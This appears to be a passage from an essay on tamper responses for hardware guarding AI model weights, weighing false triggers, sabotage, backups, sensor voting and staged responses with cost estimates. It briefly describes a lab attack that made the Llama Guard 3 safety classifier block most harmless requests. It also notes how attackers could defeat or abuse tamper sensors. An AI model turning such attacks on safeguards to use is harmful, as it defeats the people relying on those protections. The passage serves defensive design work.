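An attacker who wants to stop a service may find it easier to trigger its protections than to defeat them. In August 2023, in an incident separate from the Newag dispute, hackers triggered emergency stops by broadcasting a signal on Polish railway frequencies, according to Reuters' *Poland investigates hacking attack on state railway network* (2023). The brakes worked as designed, but the system could not verify who had sent the signal. Radio Poland's *False emergency signals stop trains across Poland* (2023) reported that the false signals stopped or delayed nearly 100 trains in at least four regions, and that a simple walkie-talkie appeared to be enough to send them.

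AI safeguards can have the same weakness. *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* (Zhang, Xiong and Mao, 2024) describes a laboratory test in which an attacker who could tamper with users' harmless requests made the safety classifier Llama Guard 3 block over 97 per cent of them. The attacker had full access to the classifier's weights, which are public. An attack on a private classifier would probably be harder.

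Deliberate triggering makes the estimate of p less reliable, because past accidents don't show how often an attacker will choose to trigger the response. Designers should also worry about sabotage, even if nobody ever tries to steal the weights, because the response could let an attacker destroy a $3 million rack for $1,000.

How much a tamper response adds to the risk of sabotage depends on how close the saboteur has to get. Someone beside a rack with a drill could wreck it whether or not it had a tamper response. The response adds a serious new danger when the saboteur can set it off from a distance, for example by crashing a software checker, blocking the delivery of licences or sending a false command. A designer can reduce this danger by letting only local physical sensors trigger a permanent response, and by making sure the owner can reverse any response to a remote signal.

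Repeated triggering can also make theft easier. An operator who has lost several days to unexplained shutdowns may make the sensor less sensitive or switch it off, and a patient thief could be waiting for that.

### Backups and second sensors

A backup reduces C more than any other measure. If one device holds the only copy of a model that cost $300 million to train, erasing its key by mistake destroys the model, and the threshold for a response is 300/(300 + 1,000), or 23 per cent. With a backup of the key, the cost of a mistaken erasure falls to the assumed $50,000 and the threshold to 0.005 per cent. The designer can then make the sensor far more sensitive.

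The backup weakens secrecy because it can also be stolen. If it added a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of the $1 billion theft, the average loss would be $1 million a year. Splitting the key among several custodians, as banks do, reduces this risk but makes recovery slower.

Requiring two sensors to agree reduces false triggers, because independent faults would almost never make both misfire in the same minute. A power surge or a hard knock can still affect both. If 1 per cent of false triggers had such a shared cause, the fleet's total would fall from 100 a year to about one. The two sensors should therefore measure different things, such as the resistance of the mesh and radio reflections inside the box.

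Requiring both sensors to agree before the device responds makes some attacks easier. If each sensor independently detects 95 per cent of real attacks, both will detect only about 90 per cent, and an attacker can block the response by disabling either one. The device also has to wait for the slower sensor. The flexHEG designers, who were mainly worried about skilled attackers, preferred to let each sensor trigger the response alone.

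A compromise is to use three sensors and trigger the response when any two are set off. Under the same assumptions, this detects over 99 per cent of attacks, and an attacker has to disable two sensors to prevent the response. The device needs more hardware, and a single event that affects more than one sensor can still cause an error.

### Human confirmation and staged responses

A sensor may be unable to distinguish an attack from a technician dropping a tool or a cooling system failing. A person can check, but an attacker can keep working in the meantime. If a guard takes five minutes to confirm an alarm, a thief could already have copied a compressed model over a fast connection.

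Investigations can also take much longer than that. Meta traced 37 training interruptions, caused by numerical errors or silently corrupted data, to seven servers, and Salpekar and colleagues report that finding the causes took several hours to several days. With 100 false triggers a year and one real attempt in ten years, staff would investigate about 1,000 false triggers for each real attempt, and might lose interest and start approving restarts without looking.

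A staged response acts immediately but delays the irreversible step. The device first stops operating and erases its working keys. Staff then inspect it and either reload the keys from a backup or disable the hardware. The IBM 4758's two-step response to overheating is a simple automatic version.

In 2017, attackers used malware called TRITON to try to reprogram safety controllers at a Saudi petrochemical refinery. According to *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study* (2022), a check on the controllers' code failed and the system shut down safely. The internal investigation that followed uncovered the malware. If an ordinary fault had caused the failure, the refinery would have lost production but could have restarted.

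Staging can also make a severe second stage easier to justify. Suppose inspectors dismiss 99 per cent of the fleet's 100 false triggers a year and never dismiss a real attack. One false trigger a year would reach the second stage, along with 0.1 real attacks, so p would be about 9 per cent at that point, far above the 0.3 per cent threshold for destroying a $3 million rack. The first stage would still cost $5 million a year in erased keys and lost time.

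The delay weakens secrecy little if the first stage has already erased the keys and any decrypted weights, but it leaves the hardware intact while people decide what to do. That is acceptable for an owner protecting its own model, because the owner controls the building and wants the inspection to succeed. But a government that has decided to break an agreement could keep the inspectors out, so staging doesn't work against it, and the full cost of every false trigger remains.
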